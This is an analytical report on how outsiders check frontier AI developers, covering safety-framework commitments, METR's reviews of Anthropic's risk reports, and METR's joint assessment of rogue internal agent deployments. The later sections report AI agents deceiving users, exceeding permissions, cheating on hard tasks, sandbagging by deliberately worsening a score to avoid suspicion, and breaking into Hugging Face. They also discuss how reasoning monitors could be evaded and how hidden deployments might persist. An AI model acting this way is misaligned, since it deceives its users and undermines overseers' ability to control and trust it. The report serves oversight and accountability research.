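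For the other five companies, the wording below comes from 2025 documents: Google DeepMind's version 3.0 (September), Meta's framework (February), xAI's framework (August), and the Microsoft and Amazon texts that SaferAI graded. Some of it may be out of date, since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) lists Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the companies that had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached.

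A company can promise that outsiders will test its security or safeguards, test its models, review its judgement of the risk, or audit whether it followed its policy. In the table, "optional" means that the company decides whether to have the check done, and "slight" means that the policy mentions the check only in passing.

| Company and date of text | Tests of security or safeguards | Tests of models | Review of risk judgement | Audit of compliance |
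|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Firm for security, optional for safeguards | Optional | Optional | By the company itself |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Optional advice | Slight | Slight | Internal review only |
| Meta, February 2025 | None | Slight | Optional advice | None |
| xAI, August 2025 | Dropped from the earlier draft | Slight | Advice on threats | By the company itself |
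| Microsoft, 2025 | Slight | Slight | Slight | Internal audit only |
| Amazon, 2025 | General red-teaming only | Described as current practice | Advice on threats | None |

*Based on OpenAI's text and, for the other companies, on the quotations and marks in Stelling and colleagues.*

The firmest wording in the policies is about security. OpenAI writes that "Security controls are validated through internal and external assessments", and it lists two standard certifications and penetration tests, in which hired attackers try to break in. Many software companies buy the same services. These checks help assess whether a thief could steal the model's weights, but they don't measure how dangerous the model is.

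OpenAI is less definite about outside testing of its safeguards against misuse. When a model approaches or reaches a new tier of risk, expert input "may include" outside stress tests. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI would likewise work with outsiders on testing safeguards if it thought this necessary and if "high quality third-party testing is available". Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all scored zero on having outsiders verify their own safeguards against misuse.

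xAI had promised more before it revised its text. Its draft of February 2025 committed the company to having external red teams test its safeguards. The version of August 2025 offers something else, namely that xAI "may also provide vetted and qualified external red teams" with unredacted copies of its publications. A red team that receives a document can find gaps in the argument, but it can't find out whether the filters work.

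Amazon's sentence about firms and academics is among the more definite because it describes something Amazon does, but it doesn't specify which models the outsiders test, when they test them, or how much they may see. OpenAI again uses "may" for independent evaluators. Another passage in its policy lists costly third-party evaluations among the evidence OpenAI considers when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, but doesn't require the company to commission any. Only xAI's policy specifies what access outside reviewers would get.

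No company scored above 50% on having outsiders repeat or carry out its capability tests. Anthropic scored 50%, OpenAI and Amazon scored 25% each, and Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI scored 10% each.

None of the six companies firmly promises that outsiders will review its judgement of risk, which would be the promise closest to an independent risk assessment. OpenAI comes nearest. It says outsiders may "provide independent expert opinions to assist the Safety Advisory Group", an internal committee, when the committee considers whether a planned release is safe. These experts could do real confirmatory review, because they would see the argument before the company acted on it. But OpenAI decides whether to ask them, and under the 2025 framework its leaders can make a decision without the committee's involvement. OpenAI's written justification for finding a model's risk acceptable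 also draws on outside advice only "as available and appropriate".

Several companies involve outsiders at an earlier stage, when working out how harm might happen. xAI names four bodies, including SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, that helped it describe how someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. Amazon says it works with governments, specialists and other companies on its threat models, and Meta consults outside experts "where relevant". This help is useful, but a biologist who tells xAI which step of making a weapon is hardest hasn't checked xAI's estimate that a particular model doesn't make that step easier.

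In these texts, none of the six companies promises an outside audit of whether it followed its policy. OpenAI will itself assess its governance framework at least once a year, and will write a plan to fix any failure to follow the European code. An earlier beta version of its Preparedness Framework went a little further, giving the preparedness team the task of coordinating with another team on "third-party auditing". SaferAI found no commitment in the second version to audits of OpenAI's adherence to it or of the company's risk assessments.

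Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils with a role in decisions about risk. Version 3.0 refers instead to the "appropriate governance function", so an outside auditor would first have to find out who was supposed to decide.

### What words like "may" permit

If a policy commits a company to commission an outside test of its safeguards before every major release, anyone can ask after a release who did the test and when. If the policy says only that the company "may" commission one, the company can skip the test without breaking its policy. The words "as appropriate" in the Seoul commitments of 2024 allow the same thing.

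OpenAI's and Amazon's wording comfortably meets the Seoul standard, and G42's promise of a yearly audit goes well beyond it. Some signatories had not kept even the weaker promise to publish a policy. Stelling and colleagues list six, including the French company Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging both to publish one.

Companies have some legitimate reasons to hedge. Nobody knows exactly which tests next year's models will need, and a company could find that no competent tester is free in the week before a release. A company can write an exception for that case without making the whole promise optional. OpenAI's 2025 condition that good testing be available would be a fairly reasonable exception on its own. But the other condition, that OpenAI must think the test necessary, leaves the decision with the company being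 assessed.

### A second set of graders

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on their conduct as well as their documents. Its summer 2026 index covers nine companies, using 37 indicators in six domains, and considers evidence up to 3 June. Seven AI researchers and governance experts graded the companies in each domain, and the institute averaged their grades.

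| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

*Grades from the Future of Life Institute; Microsoft and Amazon are not in the index.*

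In the safety frameworks domain, Anthropic ranks first and OpenAI second, as they do in SaferAI's ratings. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the domain's four indicators have the same names as SaferAI's four groups of criteria. Graders who look for the same things in similar documents will tend to agree, even if they are looking for the wrong things.

The index is more useful for checking whether the newer policies have filled the gaps of 2025. It found that the updated frameworks sometimes still lack "genuinely independent audits". It recommended that Google DeepMind establish independent audits and that Meta set up ways to audit its framework, but credited Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits. The weaknesses that SaferAI found at Google DeepMind and Meta therefore apparently remained in the summer of 2026, though the recommendations don't show exactly which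 sentences the companies had changed.

The risk assessment grades are based on what companies have done. OpenAI came first, scoring slightly higher than the two other companies that got a C+. The institute cited OpenAI's broader set of evaluations and "diverse engagement with external testing". In its policy, however, OpenAI says only that it may involve outside evaluators.

### Doing more or less than the policy requires

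A company's practice can go well beyond its policy, as OpenAI's testing of GPT-5 shows. OpenAI reports that it arranged outside assessments of the model's ability to scheme, deceive, carry out cyberattacks, plan laboratory work and work alone for long periods, in addition to the evaluations under its own framework. On 29 May 2026, one day after the company published a governance framework that repeatedly used the word "may", OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) described such evaluations as playing "a critical role". OpenAI was using outside testers and valued them, but the wording of its framework left it free to stop.

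xAI did less than it had written. According to Stelling and colleagues, it released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although its framework committed it to sharing such results. Its draft framework had also contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded them. The final framework, which appeared the following month, no longer had those thresholds.

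The study acknowledges that SaferAI's method gives a low score to a company with careful practices but a thin policy, and a high score to one that writes a good policy and then ignores it. The method also can't detect poor quality. A company that promises an external audit could choose an auditor with little expertise or independence and still earn the mark.

The Future of Life Institute sent companies a survey that included six questions on outside testing before release, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. But their answers, like the policies, are the companies' own accounts of what they do. Stelling and colleagues conclude that without independent auditing, outsiders can't distinguish a company that does more than it has written down from one that does less. Most of the policies don't promise this auditing, which would let outsiders check the companies' other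 promises.

Revisions are hard to interpret for the same reason. When xAI removed its commitment to outside tests of safeguards, it might have stopped planning such tests, or it might have continued with them and wanted fewer written obligations. SaferAI found no clear justification for the change. Anthropic, by contrast, published long explanations when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. OpenAI has promised to publish a log of material changes to its governance framework, with its reasons, within 30 days of making them.

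## Anthropic's policy and METR's reviews of its risk reports

Among the leading developers, Anthropic has gone furthest in asking outsiders to check its judgement of risk. METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. In all five, METR agreed that the risk was low, but sometimes thought Anthropic had argued the point badly.

### What the policy has said about outsiders

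The first Responsible Scaling Policy dates from 19 September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarises it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Outsiders had only a small part in enforcing this commitment, through the yearly check on procedure for which SaferAI gave Anthropic its external audit score.

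Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February 2026, changed what outsiders would review. Anthropic now writes risk reports, and a section of the policy covers external review of them. Reviewers would therefore assess the company's argument about danger, which matters more than whether it followed the right procedures.

Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, complains that this version of the policy abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The new policy's lead developer had defended the change when the policy came out, writing in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise such commitments, although it was responsible for giving people a different impression. He also thinks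 that some of the old requirements distorted the company's safety work, and he counts the move towards external review among the gains.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than retaining promises that the company won't fulfil in practice. But the analysts worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and they point out that the risk reports still rely largely on self-reporting. External review is the obvious remedy for this.

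**When Anthropic must seek a review.** In February 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic committed only to working towards a practice of seeking external review. In version 3.2, of 29 April, Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect members of the company's board, to request reviews of risk reports. The Trust had not used this power on the August 2026 report when thezvi discussed it in *Anthropic Risk Report*, and he thought that it should at least do so next time.

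Anthropic picks the reviewer, but since version 3.2 of its policy the Trust has had the power to approve the choice. This is an improvement on a company choosing alone. However, the Trust is part of Anthropic's own governance, so nobody outside the company has a say.

Anthropic's policy has a subsection on timing and reviewer access, and in practice METR's access has varied greatly. METR read a single document for one review, and had internal data and interviews over eleven weeks for another.

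Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, groups its rules on external review under three headings: selecting reviewers, timing and access, and the contents of a review. None of these headings covers what Anthropic must do after a critical review. The notes on version 3.2 describe the Trust's power to request reviews but mention no power to enforce their recommendations. Anthropic may well listen to a critical reviewer, as it has before, but the pressure to do so comes mostly from the review's publication.

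### Two reviews of sabotage risk

| Date of METR's review | What Anthropic had assessed | What METR worked from | METR's view of the risk | METR's main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Redacted and unredacted drafts, other materials | Low | The methods would not be enough for models that can subvert tests |
| 12 March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, other materials | Low | Some points needed more analysis |
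| 8 May 2026 | Automated R&D, February report | Public report and some non-public materials | Low | The report did not adequately support its conclusion |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment, August report | Anthropic's internal report only | Low | Doubts about the method |
| 5 November 2026 | Automated R&D, August report | Private report and extensive internal data | Low | The models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold |

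Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for obligations that the company's policy might create later. They assessed sabotage risk, the danger that a model would act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for instance by quietly corrupting safety research. They judged the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be very low but not negligible, and argued that this would also hold for future models within a certain scope.

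Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report with METR for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so the reviewers could compare them. METR agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic published its report on the same day as METR's review and a review by two Anthropic staff members, so readers had the criticism from the start.

The next report concerned Claude Opus 4.6, and this time the review came later. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drew on the unredacted report and other materials from Anthropic, and part of it covers the redactions for the public version. METR again agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk. It found that Anthropic presented the evidence clearly on the whole, but that more analysis would improve the report in some places.

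The review process led to changes in the report. METR started from the version of 11 February, and Anthropic sent it a revised version on 3 March. METR reviewed both, described the differences in an appendix, and said it expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the later version. Publishing both reviews was sensible because it lets readers see what the company had originally thought good enough. If a company can fix its report during the review and only a review of the final version is published, readers learn that the argument is sound but not how much the reviewer helped to make it so.

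### The staff survey

METR's third review was much more critical. It covered the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research and development (R&D). A model that can do the work of researchers in some field could speed up progress in weapons, or in AI itself, beyond people's ability to control it. Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating R&D in any field.

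METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Much of its criticism concerned a survey in which Anthropic asked its own staff how they used the model. Surveying staff is reasonable, since they use the newest models all day on real research and may notice things that a standard test misses. But METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, for several reasons.

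One was the size of the sample. Suppose (these figures are invented) that 19 employees answer a question about whether the model could replace a junior researcher, and all of them say no. If 10% of the relevant staff believed that it could, the chance of a random sample of 19 containing none of them would be:

0.9^19 ≈ 0.135

So about one survey in seven would be unanimous even if a tenth of the staff disagreed. Those who disagree might be the people who have learned to use the model best, in which case their opinion should count for more than a tenth.

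METR also objected that the questions weren't granular enough. Someone who thinks the model does 5% of a researcher's job and someone who thinks it does 70% would both answer "no" to a yes-or-no question about whether it can replace one. A company that wants an early warning needs to distinguish these estimates, because they imply very different things about the next model.

The survey's framing was also a problem, and the judgement itself was difficult. METR cited its own earlier research showing that it is hard to get calibrated answers to similar surveys, meaning answers that match the facts on average. This is because a programmer who finishes a task with a model's help never learns how long it would have taken without the model. Asking more people reduces the effect of chance, but doesn't help if most of them misjudge in the same direction.

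Anthropic also mistakenly counted one missing response as a negative one when it summarised the results. In the invented survey, this would be like asking 20 people, getting 19 answers, and reporting 20 noes. The correction is tiny if the missing person would also have said no. But nobody knows what that person thought, and a single yes would make the result less persuasive because it would no longer be unanimous.

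METR also objected to the argument's logic, and this objection became more important a few months later. Anthropic had focused on whether a model could fully automate research. The argument missed the possibility that a model that can't replace researchers could still make them much faster, which might also be dangerous.

Despite all this, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It was persuaded by evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including the results of its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. The evaluations are the better evidence, because an AI company that had automated part of its own research might not announce it, though thousands of outside users would probably notice if the model could automate a field like chemistry.

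Anthropic planned revisions in response. As in March, METR wrote two reviews, one of the report as it stood on 27 April and one that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and it recommended that readers use the first. It advised the company to survey more people, with better framing and finer answer options, and to report other evidence that would give earlier notice of progress. Such work goes out of date quickly. METR noted in a footnote to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the conclusions didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had by then.

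### A light review in October

METR published two reviews of the August 2026 risk report, sixteen days apart and on very different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. According to thezvi's summary, they questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

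The outline of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows some of what a reviewer can examine without any data. One of its main claims is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that is present in all of its behaviour and unknown to Anthropic. Anthropic supports this with four narrower claims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, how these models were trained, and tests of their behaviour. It uses "unlikely" in two of the four conclusions and only "somewhat unlikely" in the other two.

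Four moderately good reasons can add up to a very good one only if they don't all fail together. If a model can recognise tests and behave well during them, it may have misled Anthropic in the experiments, the current tests and the tests of earlier models. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It also considers its next line of defence against this kind of misalignment only "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm. Most of the reassurance therefore has to come from Anthropic's "very unlikely" estimate, a weakness that a careful reader can find without seeing any logs.

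The terms of this review were poor because Anthropic could veto its publication and redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic made no redactions, and that they changed some wording after its comments but none of their conclusions. There's no reason to doubt this. But if Anthropic had ever vetoed a damning review, outsiders might never have learned that it existed, so favourable reviews published subject to a veto are weaker evidence than they look.

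### Just under a factor of two

The second review of the August report came out on 5 November and again covered automated R&D. METR did it as part of a larger investigation of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, so it had the private version of the report and a large amount of internal data. This time Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

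Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research between the February and August reports. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the threshold is the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all activity in its AI development. The threshold is meant to give warning before the danger becomes acute, so a model can cross it while the present risk is still low.

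Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), an article on a consultancy's website, and it thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa adds that METR used the private figures to calculate the speed-up implied by one leading indicator, and got 1.97 times.

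The difference between 1.97 and 2 is very small. At 1.97 times the old speed, two years of progress take:

2 ÷ 1.97 = 1.015 years, or about 371 days

At exactly twice the old speed, research that used to take two years takes 365 days. Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to detect a difference of six days a year. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

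Anthropic can fairly say that its sentence matched its best estimate, and that it believed the true figure was probably lower. But a reader of the public report would have concluded that the company had not crossed its line, whereas its own staff thought it might have. That doubt was the most important thing to know about an early warning, and admitting it without the figures behind it would probably not have helped a competitor.

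In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". This caution was justified, because measuring how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research requires knowing how fast the company would have moved without AI, which nobody can observe. The speedup has to be estimated from indicators such as benchmark scores and staff reports, which don't fully agree. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) likewise put the speedup at around a factor of two, with wide uncertainty.

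Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than the review. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes her as saying that, from her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, it looks as if the threshold "has already been crossed". Her statement is compatible with the review because she was describing the situation in the autumn, while the review covers the models of July.

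A threshold that depends on such an uncertain number leaves a lot of room for judgement, and in August Anthropic made that judgement itself. It had a reason to prefer an estimate below two, because otherwise the measures it had planned would have been due. METR didn't accuse the company of biasing its estimate for this reason, and the private report is some evidence that it didn't, since Anthropic wrote down its doubts and gave them to an outsider. But without METR, the public would have seen only the more reassuring version.

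However, the public had to wait for the correction, because METR's verdict on the models of 15 July appeared sixteen weeks after that date. If Anthropic was working at twice its old speed, it made as much progress in that time as it would once have made in about 32 weeks. Acceleration was the risk under review, and a review that takes a fixed number of weeks falls further behind as research accelerates.

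Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, responded on the day of publication in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He didn't say whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. He promised that the company would report "in the coming weeks" on its pace and where it stood against its policy, but it had not done so by 5 November.

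### What METR had to take on trust

A confirmatory review can catch mistakes like the one in the staff survey, because a reviewer can compare the summary with the answers, or the answers with the conclusion, and find that they don't fit. The same method exposed the argument that left out partial automation and the claim that was stated more confidently in public than in private. In each case, the evidence was in material that Anthropic had handed over.

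The method fails if the material itself is wrong. If Anthropic had given METR a survey file in which someone had already changed the blank answer to a "no", the summary would have matched the file, and METR would have had nothing to object to. After the pilot, METR's staff said that they had to assume good faith for many of Anthropic's claims, and that their practices would not stand up to a developer trying to game the review. They expected verification to become more important over time.

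Withheld material is almost as hard to deal with. thezvi reports that in the autumn investigation, Anthropic declined to provide relevant information in a small number of cases because it considered the information too sensitive. METR knew about those refusals because it had asked, but it couldn't ask for documents it didn't know existed. According to Brinsa, METR worked from records and interviews and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it had no test results of its own to compare with Anthropic's figures for them.

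Nothing suggests that Anthropic falsified anything, and a company trying to deceive its reviewer would be unlikely to share the sentence about exceeding a factor of two. These reviews are still close to the lowest of the four levels in the proposed audit standard, where the auditor can find errors but not lies. More access lets METR find more errors, but to detect a lie it would need information that Anthropic doesn't control, such as results from tests METR runs itself.

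In March 2026, the month of the Opus 4.6 review, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and had discovered several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's list of publications. Someone who had only read a description of the monitoring could have asked good questions about it, but would probably not have found those vulnerabilities. METR's staff had already said after the pilot that third parties should do their own assessments, perhaps with different threat models and methods, as well as check a developer's claims.

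## The first joint risk assessment of four companies, February to March 2026

METR assessed risk at four companies together in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let its researchers study the AI agents they used internally between 16 February and 16 March. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, for example by writing and running code, without a person approving each step. On 19 May the researchers published their own judgement of the danger in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

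METR assessed whether a company's own agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission, and how hard it would be to find and stop one. METR chose this question itself. The companies didn't submit an argument for it to review, whereas Anthropic had done so with its risk reports.

Ajeya Cotra led the project with her colleague Hjalmar Wijk, according to the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Landmark new METR report* (2026). In September, writing for herself and not for METR, Cotra gave a reason for this approach in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify, so outsiders should produce their own evidence by forming and testing hypotheses, as scientists do.

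### How the assessment worked

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. This text helps assessors because a model about to cheat often writes down its plan there. Each company also shared confidential information about what its models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was improving.

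METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its confidential facts METR could publish. After that, METR wrote the public report, which runs to more than 300 pages according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made some small corrections and additions in response, but the companies had no right to approve the text. Under earlier arrangements, METR had needed companies' approval for some of its evaluation reports.

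A company could stop METR from publishing a fact but couldn't change METR's conclusion. For example, if METR had learned that agents wrote 70% of the code at one company (an invented figure), the company could have kept that number from being published, but METR could still have used it when judging how capable the agents were.

### Why METR assessed companies and not single models

Most outside testers examine one model shortly before its release. METR's *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November of that year, described a plan to assess each company as a whole instead. METR would repeat these assessments periodically and combine the results into a public judgement of whether the industry in aggregate posed a significant near-term risk.

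A test before release comes too late to catch some of the danger, because staff may already have used the model for months. A model that is never released may not be tested. The danger also depends on what the company allows its agents to do, which can change while the model and its test scores stay the same. As 80,000 Hours point out, a test of the model alone leaves out the opportunity to cause harm that the company's own systems give the model.

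Another advantage of a regular schedule is that no product launch is waiting for the assessor to finish, but the schedule also leaves gaps. METR published its findings 64 days after the period they describe. If assessments took place every six months, as 80,000 Hours expected, a company could start using a much stronger model the day after an assessment ended and run it for nearly half a year before METR saw it. Assessors could shorten these gaps by adding a check whenever a company adopts a model far more capable than the last.

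### Means, motive and opportunity

METR sorted its evidence under three headings borrowed from criminal investigation. Means are the harmful actions that agents could take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards. METR used "motive" to cover what agents tend to do, which doesn't require a theory of what an AI system really wants. It based the assessment on six key facts, and its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises two findings under each heading.

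**Means.** Agents were doing a significant amount of engineering work at the companies. When they could easily check their progress, they completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. In one test, MirrorCode, agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, even when the work would take a person weeks.

The models were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. METR showed the best models inside Anthropic 16 good and 16 bad plans for avoiding detection, and they did little better than chance at telling which were good. The test was too small to rule out a modest ability, because someone guessing would get 20 or more of the 32 right about one time in nine. But other evidence also suggests weakness in these areas. 80,000 Hours describes four attempts in which Claude Opus 4.7 had four days and $5,000 to make as much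 money as it could, and it made nothing in any of them.

**Motive.** Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR rated them by how far the agent overstepped its limits and how much it did to hide this. In one case, a model that had obtained the answer key deliberately made its own answer worse, reasoning that a perfect score would look suspicious. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. Companies report much lower rates, which 80,000 Hours attributes to easier tasks.

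METR's other finding on motive is more reassuring. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The agents seemed to overreach only to complete their current task. However, the 44 incidents came from public documents, companies' private reports and METR's own tests, so they would not include an agent that pursued power without anyone noticing. The reassurance therefore depends partly on METR's finding that the agents were poor at stealth, which makes such a case less likely.

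**Opportunity.** The most advanced models needed to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so a monitor that reads their reasoning is likely to work. METR based this partly on information about the models' architecture, which prevents them from carrying out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. It also ran tests in which models had to answer without reasoning first.

But for another part of the argument, METR had to rely on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Such training might make the reasoning look honest when it was not. METR also found that the companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, though the systems varied in quality and a capable adversary could defeat some of them.

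METR also surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers between February and April 2026, according to its posts collected in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. This was a separate study, so it doesn't measure what was happening inside the four companies. METR's *Featured Research* reports that the median respondent said AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and that respondents expected the effect to grow. METR sees reasons to doubt that the effect is so large. People are bad at judging how much the tools help them, as METR argued in May when it criticised Anthropic's survey of its own staff. The survey is reasonable evidence that technical workers find the tools useful, but poor evidence of how much AI is speeding up AI research, which would determine how soon METR's other findings go out of date.

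### Small deployments plausible, robust ones not

METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. According to 80,000 Hours, this was true of all four companies. An agent could have used roughly as much computing power as the employee it worked for, and hidden this from casual oversight.

The agents could not have made such a deployment highly robust. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) quotes METR as saying that agents lacked the ability to hide a large deployment from "an active investigation by the company", or to keep one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. Both statements assume that the company is actively responding, so they are less reassuring about a company that ignores the first odd entry in its records because its staff are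 busy with a launch.

The difference between starting a deployment and keeping it going comes largely from the number of things that an agent would have to get right. Suppose it must complete 50 steps to stay hidden, and a single mistake exposes it. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing them all is:

0.95^50 ≈ 0.08

If it gets each step right 99% of the time, the chance is much higher:

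0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

These figures are invented, and a real agent might recover from some mistakes or repeat the same one. Still, they show how a modest improvement in reliability could remove most of the protection. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust "in the coming months", so its reassuring conclusion applied to little beyond February and March.

In July, OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while working on a cybersecurity benchmark. The break-in fits METR's finding that agents overreach to do well on a task. The Decoder reports that METR then called on companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

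### The limits METR admitted

METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Of the reasons it listed, the most serious is that any company could leave without the public ever knowing it had taken part. A company could do this until it approved the release of its confidential information. By then METR had prepared its private report, so a company that disliked the report could have withdrawn. Elsewhere METR names Amazon, along with these four, among the companies it has partnered with to pilot frontier risk assessments. That may refer to separate work, but readers can't rule out that a fifth company took part in this pilot and left.

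An invented example shows how silent exits would distort the results over many such exercises. Suppose that 100 companies take part, 20 of them receive an alarming private report, and half of those 20 leave. The public would see 90 companies, of which 10 had alarming results:

10 ÷ 90 ≈ 11%

The true share was 20%. Even if every published finding were accurate, the industry would still look almost twice as safe as it was. METR let companies leave because it needed good working relationships with them, and perhaps fewer would have joined otherwise. A less damaging compromise would let a company leave but require METR to announce that it had.

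The companies could also redact or anonymise their confidential information, and METR noted this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR admits that this judgement was subjective, that it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and that some interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without any note. Their removal leaves readers with less evidence to check and probably makes the problems seem less vivid.

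In its defence, METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, no additional redacted information was important to the conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for this. Cotra herself argues that outsiders may have to trust evaluators not to lie, but as far as possible shouldn't have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. Whether a redaction matters can be one of those questions. By November, in its review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR had the right to disclose whether the company had used its redaction rights.

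METR sometimes dropped an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the core assessment. This is a sound reason, as long as METR held flattering claims to the same standard. If it cut doubtful criticisms but kept equally doubtful compliments, the report would be biased towards the companies even though each cut was defensible on its own. An assessor that hopes to be invited back could easily develop this bias without noticing.

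METR also tried to avoid drawing attention to comparisons between the companies. This needn't bias the conclusion about the four as a group, but it protects the worst of them. If three companies monitor their agents well and one does it badly, readers learn only that quality varies, and customers and regulators don't know which company to press for improvement. The company with the best practices also gets no credit for them. But companies that compete fiercely might have refused to join an exercise that ranked them.

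METR still stands by its conclusions, and says the companies gave it more direct access and more editorial independence than in its earlier evaluations. That is a fair defence of the pilot as a first attempt. A reader who commented on METR's summary was more sceptical: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

Nearly all of these pressures favour the companies. METR still found that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, which was unwelcome to the companies, so the assessment's limits give little reason to doubt that finding. Silent exits or unexplained redactions might have made METR's other finding, that agents couldn't make these deployments robust, look stronger than it was. METR's own tests of the agents' abilities give that finding some support, but it still depends on the companies having shared their most capable models and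 described their safeguards accurately.

METR was less guarded in its March to June 2026 progress report to supporters. It called the work "the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date" and said that it could bound the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. This may be true of the scientific caveats, since METR had better access than before, but the limits on accountability remained.

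### The planned second round

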